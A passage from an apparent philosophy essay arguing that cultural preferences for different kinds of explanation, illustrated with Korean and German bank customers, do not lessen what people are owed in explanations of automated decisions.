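None of these texts shows whether people obtain explanations or what they do with them. Counting requests, refusals and corrected decisions in each country would reveal far more about the need for explanation than comparing statutes.

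### From what people like to what they are owed

Suppose a large, careful study found that most South Koreans prefer externalist explanations and most Germans prefer internalist ones. This would affect how a bank should explain its decisions, just as the midwives in Tanzania had reason to explain results in Swahili. But it would not show that the bank owes either group less of an explanation.

The fact that people prefer a certain kind of explanation shows that they are owed it only if the purpose of an explanation is to please the person who receives it. Defenders of explicability say instead that people need explanations to correct mistakes, challenge unfair rules and plan. A popular explanation can fail to serve any of these purposes, as when a refused applicant prefers a false explanation about income.

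Preferences also depend on what people are used to. Someone who has always dealt with offices that never answer questions may tell a researcher that she doesn't want reasons, because asking has never done her any good. If her answer reduced what officials owed her, they would benefit from having ignored her. The same difficulty arises in Western countries, where many of Carroll and colleagues' participants cared mainly about liability. If preferences settled the matter, these participants would have no claim to an explanation, but Germans don't lose their rights under European law by being indifferent to them.

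A relativist could reply that the purposes explanations serve matter more in some cultures than in others. This better argument has some force against Vredenburgh's appeal to planning, since people who decide as a household may have less use for advice addressed to one person. It has much less force against the need to correct mistakes. A mistyped debt leads to a refused loan in Seoul as surely as in Stuttgart, and the applicant or the family has to find out about the mistake before they can have it corrected.

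People can decline an explanation, as some patients ask not to hear the details of a diagnosis. But neither one person's choice nor a national average reliably predicts what another person wants. Suppose 70% of a bank's Korean customers preferred an explanation of the bank's policy, and 60% of its German customers preferred an explanation of how the model weighed their data. If the bank chose by nationality, it would send the wrong version to 30% of the Koreans and 40% of the Germans. It could instead offer both versions and let customers choose. Either version would have to mention the customer's address if the bank had denied the loan because of it.
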